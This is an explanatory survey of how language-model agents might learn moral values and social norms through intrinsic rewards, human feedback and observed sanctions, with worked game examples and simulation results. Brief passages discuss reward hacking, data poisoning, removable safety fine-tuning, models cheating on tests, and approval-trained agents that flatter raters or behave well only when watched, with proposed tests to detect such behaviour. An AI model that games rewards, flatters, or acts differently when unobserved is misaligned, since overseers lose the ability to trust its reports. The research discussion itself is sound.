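# Moral rewards and social learning in language-model agents

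## What it means for a language-model agent to learn a norm

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Companies mostly give these models values by training them on people's ratings of their answers, or by checking the answers against written principles. Researchers have also proposed turning a moral value into a number and training the model to raise it, or placing the model among other agents so that it can work out what the group allows from how they act and react. Either of these proposed methods can produce a model that behaves well. It is harder to settle whether the model has learned a value or a norm, partly because people use "learn" to mean quite different things.

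### Agents and rewards

An LLM agent is a language model set up to choose actions in an environment. The simplest way to build one, as Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) explain in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, is to let certain tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes) stand for moves. The prompt describes a game, reports the previous round and asks for either "action1" or "action2", and a program plays whichever one the model writes. Other agents write computer code or operate software tools. The model may be the same one that answers questions in a chat window, but here its output affects what happens in the environment.

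Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment and picks an action according to its policy, its rule for choosing an action in each state. The environment then returns a new state and a number, the reward. Over many steps, training shifts the policy towards actions that bring more total reward, with later rewards counting for less than earlier ones. In a language model, the policy is the set of probabilities the model assigns to possible next tokens, which depend on its weights, the model's billions of adjustable numbers. If "action1" brings a high reward, training adjusts the weights to make "action1" more likely after a similar prompt. This is a form of fine-tuning, further training that changes the weights of an existing model. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, because without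 it the trained model might lose its ability to write coherent sentences.

In a game, the obvious source of reward is the score, which is called the game reward or, in the technical literature, the extrinsic reward. An intrinsic reward comes from a formula that expresses a value the designer has chosen, and it can replace the game reward or add to it. The term comes from psychology, where a person who takes a job for the autonomy rather than the money is intrinsically motivated. *Hybrid Approaches for Moral Value Alignment in AI Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2023) describes an early success with the idea in machine learning, an agent that was rewarded for reaching unfamiliar states and so behaved as if curious. A moral version might reward the agent for the total points all players earn, or penalise it for breaking a promise.

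The word "intrinsic" can mislead, because the designer chooses the formula for an intrinsic reward and the training program computes it, just as it computes the score. Researchers disagree about whether training on this reward gives the model a value or only a habit that happens to score well.

### How models usually get their values

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a second model (the reward model) learns from their choices to score answers, and those scores guide the fine-tuning (*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, 2026). A variant called direct preference optimisation skips the reward model and trains on the comparisons themselves. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic has used since 2023, a language model applies written principles to guide the feedback. Anthropic's current principles are in a long document,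 *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026). Anthropic says that its Claude models use the document to write training conversations and rank possible responses, and that later models train on the results. OpenAI has a similar document, the Model Spec, which it uses as a target for training and testing.

Tennant and colleagues object that the ratings are expensive to collect, that the raters may not be representative, and that the resulting values stay implicit in a reward model, so human overseers never see them stated. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that raters also differ with culture, expertise and even tiredness, whereas the usual statistical model assumes that they all share one underlying preference. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) discusses this weakness at length. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri,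 Choi and colleagues (2026) doubt that many of the ratings express a preference at all. When they removed highly inconsistent raters from their data, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

The complaint about hidden values applies less to written principles, since anyone can read them. But a published document records what the developer intends, and the model may behave differently. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that a model can give the right outputs in training "for unintended reasons" and then misbehave in new situations. Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) also object, in *Reading the Room*, that these methods align a model with individuals, or with an aggregate of individuals, while norms belong to groups.

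### Two senses of "learn"

Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, and the change persists in every later conversation. In-context learning changes the model's behavior through text in the prompt, without changing the weights. A model given the line "the user is a beginner" at the start of a conversation will explain more, but the effect does not carry over to a new conversation without that line.

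Much of the research on norms relies on the second kind. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) places a model as a newcomer in a simulated community with a hidden rule. The model writes down its best guess at the rule as it goes along, and the researchers put its last guess into the prompt for the final test. Without that text, the model would know no more about the community than it did on arrival. Software can store such notes and supply them again later, so in-context learning need not be brief, but it lasts only in the notes.

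The two senses raise different doubts about whether an agent has learned a norm. If a fine-tuned agent cooperates in a new conversation, something in it has changed, but the change may be only a tendency to produce the token that used to earn reward. An agent that cooperates after reading a long record of other players cooperating may only be continuing the pattern in that record.

### Norms, conventions and values

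Li and colleagues open with a new employee's first day at a care home, and the setting serves for all three terms.

If the staff call the common room "the lounge", that is a convention, a shared practice that people follow because others do. A newcomer who says "the day room" gets a puzzled look at most, and soon switches because it is easier. Agents can develop such regularities just by adapting to one another. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) calls these bottom-up regularities "interaction norms" and distinguishes them from social norms, which operate on a broader collective level.

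Suppose also that there is a norm against changing the television channel while residents are watching. Li and colleagues define a norm as a public classification of behaviour as permissible or impermissible, backed by observable sanctions. Their definition distinguishes what is possible from what is permitted. The new employee can change the channel with the remote control, but will then face a sanction, a visible cost or mark of disapproval for breaking the norm. Sanctions need not be severe. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute includes mockery, criticism and exclusion, and it puts most weight on punishment by third parties, who enforce the group's classification even when the offence did not affect them.

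Sanctions often don't make clear which norm was broken. Wynn and colleagues note that people commonly enforce norms through silence or avoidance, which leave the offender to guess what was wrong. The offender may not be able to work out the norm by reasoning either, because many norms, such as dress codes and greeting rituals, are arbitrary. Learning norms under these conditions takes what these researchers call normative competence, the ability to infer a community's norms from its behaviour and sanctions and to act on them.

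*Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) distinguishes norms, which determine which actions are permitted or prohibited, from moral values, which determine which outcomes are preferable. An employee who cares whether the residents are comfortable will fetch a blanket for someone who looks cold, even though no rule requires it and no one would disapprove if they didn't. The same employee might break a norm that was making residents miserable. An agent could follow every norm of the house without holding any of the values, and a kind agent could keep breaking norms it hadn't noticed, so evidence that an agent has learned one is not necessarily evidence that it has learned the other.

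### Two games with numbers

Experiments need situations in which good behaviour costs something, and most of them use social dilemmas: situations in which each participant does better by acting selfishly, but all do worse if everyone does. The best known is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or to defect, that is, to betray the other. With the payoffs that Tennant and colleagues use, the four possible results are these:

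| Agent | Other player | Agent's points | Other player's points | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Cooperates | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Cooperates | Defects | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Defects | Cooperates | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Defects | Defects | 1 | 1 | 2 |

If an agent's reward is its own points, it does better by defecting, whatever the other player does. If the other player cooperates, the agent gets 4 points for defecting and 3 for cooperating. If the other player defects, it gets 1 for defecting and 0 for cooperating. The other player can reason the same way, and the two end up with 1 point each when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

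If the agent's reward is instead the sum in the last column, cooperating yields 6 and defecting 4 against a cooperator, compared with 4 and 2 against a defector. Cooperation is now the better choice whatever the other player does, though the rules and scores haven't changed. This is the simplest form of intrinsic reward, and Tennant and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model on this reward and others.

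Cooperation is harder to interpret in a repeated game, because players can respond to earlier moves. The well-known strategy tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Over ten rounds against tit-for-tat, an agent that always cooperates gets 30 points. An agent that always defects gets 4 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, for a total of 13. The best possible total is 31, which takes nine rounds of cooperation and a defection in the last round, when tit-for-tat can no longer retaliate. An entirely selfish player with some foresight would therefore cooperate in nine rounds out of ten, so cooperation with a partner who retaliates is weak evidence of a moral value.

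The public goods game extends the dilemma to a group. Each player receives some tokens and decides how many to put into a common pot. The organiser multiplies the pot and divides it equally among all the players, including those who gave nothing. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, write a player's payoff as

$$\pi_i = (e - c_i) + \frac{\alpha \sum_{j} c_j}{N}$$

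where $e$ is the number of tokens each player starts with, $c_i$ is what player $i$ contributes, $\alpha$ is the multiplier and $N$ is the number of players.

*Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) starts its game with ten players, ten tokens each and a multiplier of 3. If everyone contributes all their tokens, the pot of 100 grows to 300 and each player ends with 30. If one player free-rides by keeping its tokens, the pot of 90 grows to 270 and every player receives 27. The nine contributors end with 27 and the free-rider with 37. If everyone free-rides, each player ends with the 10 tokens it started with.

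The multiplier creates the temptation to keep tokens. Each token put in the pot becomes three, but the giver gets back only a tenth of that, 0.3 of a token, and so loses 0.7 by giving, while the group as a whole gains two. The game is a dilemma only if the multiplier is between 1 and the number of players. At 1 or below, the group gains nothing from contributions, and above the number of players, even a selfish player profits from giving.

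Sanctions can make free-riding unprofitable. In the version that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran, a player could spend one token to take three away from another player. In the ten-player example, if three contributors each spend a token to punish the free-rider, its total falls from 37 to 28, less than the 30 it would have had by contributing. But each punisher's total also falls, from 27 to 26, while the other six contributors benefit from the same deterrent without spending anything, so enforcing the norm is a social dilemma too.

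An agent that contributes all ten tokens may value the good of the group, or may have worked out that three of its neighbours are ready to punish. It may also be copying what the others did last time, or repeating a move that training once rewarded. The contribution alone doesn't show which. Hu and colleagues separate compliance that depends on the setting from internalisation, which means keeping to a norm after the group, audience or incentive that produced it is gone. For a model trained on a moral reward, the corresponding test is transfer, which means that the trained behaviour appears in situations unlike those of training. Both tests are meant to show whether an agent that behaves well has acquired a value or norm that it would carry elsewhere, or has only adjusted to the game it trained on and the group it was in.

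## Arguments for and against grounding values in rewards or social approval

Someone who wants an agent to behave well can write rules for it or give it examples and let it infer the pattern. Machine ethics researchers call these approaches top-down and bottom-up. Tennant and colleagues treat them as the ends of a continuum, and argue that most existing methods are close to one end or the other, while the better options are in between.

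### Written rules, learned values and hybrids

In a fully top-down approach, a programmer writes moral rules in a formal logic and software checks each action against them. Anyone can read the rules, and a regulator can tell when the agent has broken one. But the rules must also cover situations the programmer never imagined, and even a basic word like "harm" means different things on a road and in a hospital ward. The rules also miss preferences that people can't put into words. Rules can conflict too. A robot may do nothing if every available action breaks one of its rules, and researchers have reported such deadlocks in real machines. Ranking the rules would break the deadlock, but people disagree about how to rank them.

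Methods at the bottom-up end learn values without a stated principle. They include training on human feedback and inverse reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm infers from people's behavior what reward they seem to be pursuing. Such methods can pick up things that people find hard to define. For example, language models became less toxic after training on people's rankings, though no one had defined toxicity for every possible sentence. But these methods also give the designer less control. A learning agent may find reward hacks, which are unintended ways of scoring well, and an attacker can plant misleading examples in the training data. In social dilemmas, agents that each learn from their own points often settle into defecting against one another, whereas people playing the same games find ways to cooperate.

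In a hybrid method, the designer chooses the principle and the agent learns from experience how to act on it. Tennant and colleagues count a wide range of systems as hybrid. One uses a supervisor program, written in the logic of obligation, to remove forbidden actions from a learning agent's options. The program relaxes its standard if no option fully complies. This system is near the top-down end of the range, while Constitutional AI is nearer the bottom-up end, because language models interpret the written principles and the trained model learns from their feedback. Intrinsic moral rewards fall in the middle. If an agent's reward is the sum of both players' points, the designer has set the aim, but the agent must still learn which moves serve it against which partners, whereas a rule such as "always cooperate" would already specify the moves.

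This is a good argument about what a designer can inspect, since a moral reward is a short formula and anyone who dislikes it can say why. The trained policy is much harder to interpret because it is spread over the weights of a neural network, so a clear formula doesn't guarantee an agent that is easy to understand. Hybrids also share a weakness that Tennant and colleagues list for bottom-up methods. Fine-tuning may create only a "safety wrapper", a thin layer of good behaviour over an otherwise unchanged model, and further fine-tuning can remove it. This concern applies to language models fine-tuned on a moral reward as well as those fine-tuned on human ratings.

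### How people learn right from wrong

The first argument for social learning is that people mostly learn right from wrong without a written code. In 2013 the psychologists Fiery Cushman and Molly Crockett each proposed that moral judgement relies on the same kinds of reinforcement learning as other choices. One kind attaches a value to an action based on how it has turned out before, while another predicts and compares the consequences of each option. Through the first kind, a child who hits a playmate and then faces tears and an angry parent comes to feel that hitting is bad. Because the feeling is attached to hitting itself, it can persist when hitting would do no harm. Cushman and colleagues had already found something similar in adults. Volunteers who fired a fake gun at an experimenter showed a physical stress reaction, although they knew the gun couldn't hurt anyone.

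If this theory is right, part of human morality is itself a trained habit, so finding such a habit in an AI agent would not by itself show that the agent lacks something people have. The philosopher Peter Railton goes further and argues that moral intuitions can be intelligent. Feelings that people learn from experience can come to track what matters in a situation, much as an experienced driver slows down on a bad road before being able to say what is wrong with it. Unlike a simple habit, such an intuition would adjust when circumstances changed.

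People also learn from what happens to others. In an experiment Albert Bandura published in 1965, children watched a film of an adult attacking an inflatable doll. Some saw the adult rewarded afterwards, some saw the adult punished, and some saw no consequences. The children who saw the punishment imitated the attack less. Bandura then offered all the children treats for showing what the adult had done, and the difference between the groups largely disappeared. They had all learned the behaviour, and the punishment had affected only whether they chose to perform it. Similarly, an AI agent that avoids an act after seeing another agent punished for it may have learned that the act is wrong, or only that the act is likely to be punished in that setting.

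Approval and disapproval can themselves act as rewards and punishments. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* argues that they have done so since early in human history, and that they start the process by which norms pass from person to person. The essay uses "norm" to mean any regularity in behaviour, so its argument better explains how a practice spreads than how people come to think it obligatory.

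Psychologists disagree about how much that extra step depends on specialised mechanisms. Emotion Researcher's *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations* describes a human "norm system", mechanisms that lead people to learn the rules around them, follow them and punish those who don't. Many supporters of this view think that people inherit these mechanisms genetically. Heyes rejects that claim in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*. Her alternative gives culture a larger role and starts from behaviour, namely how people comply with norms, enforce them and comment on one another's conduct. If general learning and the right social environment are enough, a capable language model might acquire norms as people do, but if people depend on inherited mechanisms, engineers may have to build a substitute.

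These theories don't cover what an agent has to learn when it enters a new community. In 2012, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and the political scientist Barry Weingast answered that it has to learn which acts the community publicly classes as wrongful and punishes. Li and colleagues based their definition of a norm on this answer. For a designer, this kind of learning has an advantage over both rules and rewards, because nobody has to write the classification down in advance. A care robot could learn the different habits of each care home from the reactions of its staff.

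### Sympathy and approval as built-in rewards

A sanction can teach an agent only if the agent minds it. Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of hypothetical brain-like AI, has a theory of why people mind sanctions. In *Social drives 1* (2025), he treats the human brain as a reinforcement learner whose built-in reward function includes dozens of drives, such as avoiding pain and eating when hungry. He proposes that a single circuit deep in the brain produces much of human social motivation. In his account, the circuit's effect depends on whether you see the other person as a friend or an enemy, and on whether that person is thinking about you.

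| | The person is not thinking about you | The person is thinking about you |
|---|---|---|
| **You see a friend** | Sympathy Reward: you want them to be happy | Approval Reward: you want them to think well of you |
| **You see an enemy** | Schadenfreude Reward: you want them to suffer | Provocation Reward: you want to pick a fight |

Byrnes would leave the bottom row out of an AI. He is interested in the top row, sympathy and approval, because the two rewards restrain each other. An agent with sympathy alone would want people to feel pleasure and might not care whether they had agreed to it. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), he says such an agent might strap everyone to tables on heroin drips. Most people would be horrified by that plan, and an agent that also cared what people thought of it would find their horror unpleasant.

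In the theory, thinking can trigger the reward. Byrnes compares this to fear of spiders. If you see a large spider and then close your eyes, you don't relax, because the thought of the spider is enough to keep you afraid. Imagining a friend's disapproval can likewise be unpleasant even if the friend will never find out. This gives a possible mechanism for internalisation, since a person who follows a norm in private may still be rewarded by imagining other people's approval.

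In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, Byrnes observes that almost all reward functions in the research literature are "behaviorist", meaning they depend on what the agent does and what happens next, not on what it is thinking. To give a machine a human-like reward function, engineers would have to find or create concepts of human emotion inside it, label them, and make the reward respond when the machine thinks of a person in those terms. Nobody knows how to do this. The brain circuit that would produce such rewards in humans is also a hypothesis, and in *We need a field of Reward Function Design* Byrnes treats it as an open question whether any reward function would make an AI care about human welfare for its own sake.

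The proposal applies only indirectly to LLM agents. Byrnes agrees that language models already behave to some extent as if they had an Approval Reward, which he attributes to their training on human writing. Optimists take this as a sign that the human pattern can carry over, while pessimists think it will break down as the models grow more capable. Byrnes takes no side, because he doesn't expect language models to lead to the kind of AI he is worried about.

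### Does the reward become the goal?

In 2022 the AI researcher Alex Turner argued, under the slogan "reward is not the optimisation target", that reward is a signal that changes the agent. It strengthens whatever processes led to the rewarded action, and those processes need not have anything to do with reward. If he is right, an agent trained on a moral reward will not necessarily end up wanting what the reward measures.

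Suppose a trainer presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. Just before each press, the robot was spotting rubbish, picking it up and carrying it, so training strengthens the tendency to do those things. The robot may never come to care about the button. If it later discovers what the button does, it has no obvious reason to seize the button, since pressing it doesn't put rubbish in a bin. Turner compared this with evolution, which selected humans for leaving descendants, though humans mostly want other things, such as food and company.

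Turner aimed much of the argument at people who feared that a trained AI would inevitably try to seize control of its own reward signal. It is reassuring on that point, but it raises a problem for moral rewards. In a Prisoner's Dilemma where the agent's reward is the sum of both players' points, cooperating always increases the sum. Training will therefore strengthen a concern for the total, if the model has one, but it will equally strengthen a liking for the word "cooperate" or a tendency to write "action1". All three earn the same reward in every round, so training on that reward can't favour one over the others.

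Turner's case has limits, some of which he has pointed out himself. He was writing about a particular family of algorithms and had robots in mind more than language models. A robot that starts from nothing has no thoughts about reward for training to strengthen. A language model has read about reward before reinforcement learning begins, and Turner now accepts that training could reinforce thoughts about it. Some critics go further and say that language models plainly pursue reward, because they so often cheat on tasks. Turner answers that a model that cheats on a programming test has found an unintended way to pass it, which differs from seeking the reward signal for its own sake.

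Supporters of moral rewards can accept nearly all of this. They need training to strengthen something good, but the agent doesn't have to want its reward. They can make this more likely by varying the games so that good motives and other habits don't always earn the same reward. If the label for cooperation changes from game to game, a preference for "action1" no longer earns reward reliably. If the payoffs change so that mutual defection sometimes produces the larger total, a fixed habit of cooperating also stops earning reward reliably, while a concern for the total still does.

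The reward itself can be mistaken. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy point out in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often mix people's real goals with their beliefs about how to reach them. A designer who rewards cooperation because it usually benefits everyone is rewarding a means to that benefit. If circumstances changed so that cooperation made everyone worse off, an agent that had learned the reward perfectly could go on cooperating.

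This objection can be tested with a prompt that describes a game in which defection helps both players. An agent that learned to raise the players' total payoff should choose the move called "defect", while one that learned a habit of cooperating should still choose "cooperate". To find out whether an agent pursues reward for its own sake, researchers would need a different test, in which it chooses between finishing the task without reward and getting the reward without finishing the task.

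### Putting several duties into one number

A moral reward is a single number, but morality seems to involve several duties that can conflict. Suppose an agent earns one point for each point its group gains and loses five for breaking a promise. It will break a promise whenever doing so gains the group six points or more. The designer can raise the penalty to five hundred, but the agent will still break a promise if the gain is large enough. Many people think that anyone who treats promises this way misunderstands what a promise is.

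In *MoralityGym*, Rosen, Singh and colleagues (2026) criticize existing methods on similar grounds and respond by ranking the duties. In one of their test cases, a version of the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless the agent intervenes. The agent can do nothing, flip a switch so that the trolley kills three people on another track, or push a bystander into its path, which kills the bystander and saves the five. Two norms apply to the choice, one against causing harm by direct personal action and the other in favor of keeping the harm as small as possible.

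For each norm the agent gets a mark from 0 to 1. On the personal-harm norm, it gets 1 for never pushing anyone. On the other norm, the mark is 1 minus the share of the five possible deaths that occur. If the designer ranks personal harm first, the combined score is

$$M = \frac{200\,M_{\text{no push}} + 1\,M_{\text{few deaths}}}{201}$$

The 200 comes from a rule that makes the higher norm win. Rosen and colleagues choose the smallest difference in marks that should count, here 0.01, and set the upper weight so that a gain of 0.01 on the higher norm outweighs anything the lower norm can offer. A gain of that size adds 2 to the top of the fraction, and a perfect mark on the lower norm adds only 1. Reversing the ranking swaps the weights, which gives these scores:

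| Action | Deaths | Score with "don't push" ranked first | Score with "few deaths" ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 5 | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| Flip the switch | 3 | 0.997 | 0.403 |
| Push the bystander | 1 | 0.004 | 0.796 |

A single number can express a priority among duties, at least approximately. Economists have known since the 1950s that it can't express an absolute priority between quantities that vary continuously, so Rosen and colleagues ignore differences below 0.01. But the ranking is very rigid. If "don't push" ranks first, a policy that lets all five people die scores better than one that saves everybody but carries a 1% chance of pushing someone. Most people who think it wrong to push the bystander would not accept that result. They weigh duties differently as the stakes change, which a fixed ranking doesn't allow.

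The table also shows how much depends on the designer. Swapping two weights changes the best action from flipping the switch to killing a bystander, and the mathematics can't determine which ranking is right. Tennant and colleagues put this question outside the scope of their argument, saying that the values are interchangeable and a user can supply others. Their best defence is that every method involves such a choice. A company that trains on human ratings makes it when it picks the raters. A formula has the advantage that people can see what they disagree about, but writing it doesn't give anyone the authority to settle the disagreement.

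Multi-objective reinforcement learning instead gives the agent a separate score for each value, or for each group of people, and looks for a policy that accommodates all of them. This avoids some deadlocks, but when no policy satisfies everyone, somebody still has to decide which scores to prioritize.

Experiments can show whether an agent trained on a combined score follows the intended ranking of duties in dilemmas that are new to it, but they can't settle which duties should come first. Rosen and colleagues built 98 dilemmas for such tests, and the standard safe-learning algorithms they tried showed serious limitations.

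### When the community is wrong

Social learning seems to spare the designer from choosing a moral theory, because the community has already chosen one. But many norms that communities enforce are arbitrary. Researchers call these "silly rules", and some simulations suggest that they can help a group enforce its important rules. An agent that learned a few silly rules would do little damage. The more serious problem is that communities have enforced cruel rules with the same confidence.

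On buses in Montgomery, Alabama, in 1955, Black passengers had to give up their seats to white passengers when the driver told them to, and police arrested people who refused, including Rosa Parks that December. The rule was a norm in Hadfield and Weingast's sense because it publicly classified behaviour and carried visible sanctions. An agent new to the city but good at learning norms would have learned it quickly. Li and colleagues' benchmark for this ability includes norms that reserve certain seats or doors for certain social groups, which the simulation marks by shirt colour. Those norms are deliberately arbitrary and hurt nobody, but they resemble the bus rule in form, and an agent that watched only for sanctions would have no reason to treat the two differently.

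An unjust norm may arise even without a human community. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* describes a hypothetical social welfare scenario in which interacting agents end up implicitly scoring people.

One reply is that knowing a norm differs from endorsing it. Rosa Parks understood the bus seating rule as well as the driver did, and a reformer who doesn't know a place's rules is unlikely to change them. On this view, normative competence is a skill, like knowing the local language, and an agent needs some other source of judgement about which norms deserve obedience.

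From the 1970s onwards, Elliot Turiel and other developmental psychologists asked children about rules. Even young children tended to say that hitting another child would be wrong at any school, even if the teacher allowed it, but that wearing pyjamas to school was wrong only where there was a rule against it. Turiel called rules like the one against hitting moral and rules like the one against pyjamas conventional, a broad term that covers dress codes and other arbitrary norms that people enforce. An agent that drew the same distinction could follow a dress code because the community cares about it, and refuse to enforce segregated seating because of what the rule does to people, whatever the authorities allow.

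The line between morality and convention is less clear than Turiel's interviews with children suggest. In 1993 Jonathan Haidt, Silvia Koller and Maria Dias reported that many people in Brazil and the United States condemned offensive but harmless acts, such as cleaning a toilet with the national flag, in the same way the children had condemned hitting. Daniel Kelly, Stephen Stich and colleagues found in 2007 that adults judged some harmful acts, such as whipping a sailor, more acceptable if the authorities permitted them at the time. Defenders of segregation also thought of it as a moral matter. An agent that learned from them how to tell morality from convention could learn to make the same mistake.

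Byrnes's theory suggests a different check, since an agent with a Sympathy Reward would find it unpleasant when a norm causes suffering. That might work for some victims, but Byrnes notes in *Social drives 1* that people often relieve this discomfort without helping anyone. They look away, decide that the victim is an enemy or hardly a person, or persuade themselves that the victim is doing fine. One of his examples is indifference to the suffering of slaves. Sympathy is therefore liable to fail for the people a community has already taught its members to disregard.

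An experiment could test whether an agent treats moral and arbitrary norms differently, though it could not settle whether segregation was wrong. A simulated community could punish a harmless act and leave a harmful one unpunished. Asking the agent for its opinion would be a weak test, because language models are trained on a great deal of text about standard examples of the two kinds of norm, such as rules about hitting and pyjamas, and can repeat the expected answer. A stronger test would be whether the agent still avoids the harmful act when everyone around it benefits from doing it.

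### Seeking approval instead of deserving it

Approval is evidence of good behaviour, but people can win it by only appearing to behave well. Byrnes raises this problem for his own proposal in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, where he imagines a trainer who secretly presses a reward button on noticing a robot follow a rule. He predicts that the robot will develop a desire "to be noticed following the rules". That desire produces the same behaviour as respect for the rules while the trainer is watching, but different behaviour once the trainer looks away.

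He also gives a reason to expect the worse result. If an AI learns from the reactions of a person named Hugh, he will sometimes approve because it was honest, sometimes because it was helpful and sometimes because it flattered him. His approval is common to all these occasions. Seeming honest to Hugh is also easier to learn than being honest, because he reacts immediately to how the AI comes across, while the truth may never affect anything he sees. Turner's objection leaves it unclear what a reward will strengthen, but this argument gives a definite reason to expect that it will strengthen the wrong thing. Language models trained on people's ratings do tend to flatter.

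A natural reply is to improve the judge. In the 2010s the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed agents that do only what their supervisors would want. Byrnes explains in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* that such an agent wouldn't lie, because its supervisors wouldn't want it to. Arbital's *Approval directed agents* describes how the supervisor could judge an action much better than a quick human reaction would, using hindsight, powerful computers, many assistants and a very long time to think. Such a supervisor would presumably rate flattery poorly.

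Grounding values in what an improved supervisor would approve narrows the gap between what people approve and what is right, but doesn't close it. The improved supervisor is largely hypothetical, so the agent has to predict that supervisor's judgments, and training can correct its predictions only with ratings from real people who have limited time. Better information also corrects only some errors. A supervisor who sincerely believed in segregated buses could have studied the question for years with many assistants and still approved of segregation.

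Byrnes also worries that a very powerful AI might not fear being caught and shamed, a fear that often makes people behave well among equals. He gives arguments on both sides in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*. He writes that when he is tempted to say something untrue, he imagines being found out, and that an AI clever enough to be sure of escaping detection would lose this restraint. But he would dislike being caught in a lie even by someone who didn't mind, and he is happy to contradict people who will think less of him for it. He concludes that pride in being honest restrains him, and that this kind of pride can survive a difference in power, but only under certain conditions.

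For that reason, Byrnes would not start from Hugh's approval. He compares two ways someone might become a proud wine expert. One person admires friends who know about wine and wants to impress them. Another simply loves wine, comes to admire others who love it, and then takes pride in being like them. Byrnes thinks the second route is more promising for AI. An AI that disliked being confused and enjoyed understanding things might come to take pride in being accurate and in sharing what it knew. He admits that the scheme looks convoluted and that he is still unsure of the mechanism it depends on.

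Researchers could test the objection by training an agent on approval and then giving it tasks in which a false answer would please the rater more than a true one. They would vary whether the rater can check the answer. If the agent is truthful only when the rater can check, it has learned to seek approval. Consistent truthfulness would be harder to interpret, because an approval-seeking agent would also tell the truth even when the rater cannot check, if it inferred that someone might be checking.

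## Simulations of simple learning agents with moral rewards

Before researchers trained language models on moral rewards, they tried these rewards on much simpler learning programs. The programs had no language and no built-in concept of cooperation or punishment. Their behavior came from the reward, the game, the learning method and the other players, so the effect of a reward is fairly easy to trace.

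### Moral theories as formulas

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023), in *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, turned several moral theories into rewards for pairs of agents that played each other 10,000 times. Each agent saw only the two moves of the previous round. There are four such pairs of moves and two possible replies, so everything an agent learned fitted into a table of eight numbers, each estimating how much reward a reply would bring in the long run. After every round the program adjusted one of the eight:

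$$Q_{\text{new}} = Q_{\text{old}} + 0.01\,(R + 0.9\,Q_{\text{next}} - Q_{\text{old}})$$

In this method, called Q-learning, $R$ is the reward the agent has just received and $Q_{\text{next}}$ is its highest estimate for the situation it now faces. The agents chose replies at random at first and gradually shifted to the one with the higher estimate.

For a selfish agent, $R$ was its own points. For the moral agents, one of these formulas replaced the points, with $R_M$ standing for the agent's own points and $R_O$ for the other player's:

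| Agent | Reward for one round |
|---|---|
| Utilitarian | $R_M + R_O$ |
| Deontological | −5 for defecting if the other player cooperated in the previous round, otherwise 0 |
| Equality | $1 - \dfrac{\lvert R_M - R_O \rvert}{R_M + R_O}$ |
| Kindness | 5 for cooperating, otherwise 0 |
| Mixed | Half the equality reward, plus 0.5 for cooperating |

Utilitarianism is based on total welfare, and deontological ethics is based on duties, in this case the duty not to betray someone who has just cooperated. The last three agents represent virtue ethics, which is based on character traits.

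The pairs played three games. In this version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player earned 3 points for mutual cooperation and 2 for mutual defection. If only one defected, the defector got 4 and the cooperator got 1. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, mutual defection is the worst result for both players, so even a selfish player does better by cooperating with a defector. In the Stag Hunt, mutual cooperation gives each player the most points, and the only reason to defect is fear that the other player will.

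In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the selfish agent learned to defect against everyone. The utilitarian, deontological, kind and mixed agents kept cooperating with it in all 100 runs, and they always cooperated with one another. The utilitarian agent's reward favoured cooperating even with a defector, because that yields a total of 5 points and defecting yields 4. The deontological agent earned 0 for either reply to a defection, so its reward gave it no reason to keep cooperating. Its continued cooperation may be an accident of how the program chose between equal estimates.

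The equality agent defended itself better because its reward depends only on how evenly the points are split. A split of 4 points to 1 scores 0.4, while mutual defection scores a perfect 1, the same as mutual cooperation. The agent ended in mutual defection with the selfish agent in every run and with a copy of itself in half the runs, and it exploited the other moral agents in 15–20% of runs. Tennant and colleagues found that it slowly learned to cooperate when trained for much longer. Over the standard 10,000 rounds, though, it achieved less equality than the other moral agents, even those whose rewards were not based on equality.

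The selfish agent behaved differently in different games. It reached mutual cooperation with the four cooperative agents in over 40% of runs of the Volunteer's Dilemma and over 55% of runs of the Stag Hunt. Two selfish agents reached mutual cooperation in 21% of runs of the Volunteer's Dilemma. The selfish agents had no moral reward, so cooperation in these two games is poor evidence that an agent has one.

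### Mixed populations and the choice of partner

Experiments with pairs leave out an important part of social life, the freedom to avoid people who treat you badly. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents*, put 16 agents together and let each choose a partner after seeing everyone's last move. They added four antisocial types that mirrored the moral ones, such as an agent rewarded for making the total payoff as small as possible. Each population had eight agents of one type and one of each of the eight others. The agents learned with small neural networks instead of tables and played 30,000 rounds of partner selection. The Prisoner's Dilemma was slightly harsher than in the 2023 study. Mutual defection gave each player 1 point instead of 2, and a cooperator facing a defector got 0 instead of 1.

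Populations with a utilitarian or kind majority reached the most cooperation, about 70%. Those with a deontological majority reached only about 60%, although their deontological members almost always cooperated. The deontological agents' reward penalised them for defecting against a cooperator. Because every agent made a random move 5% of the time, they occasionally broke this rule by accident when playing with a cooperative partner. They couldn't break it with a known defector, so they learned to choose the most aggressive partners available, who then exploited them. They earned the fewest game points of any type, while their moral reward stayed high.

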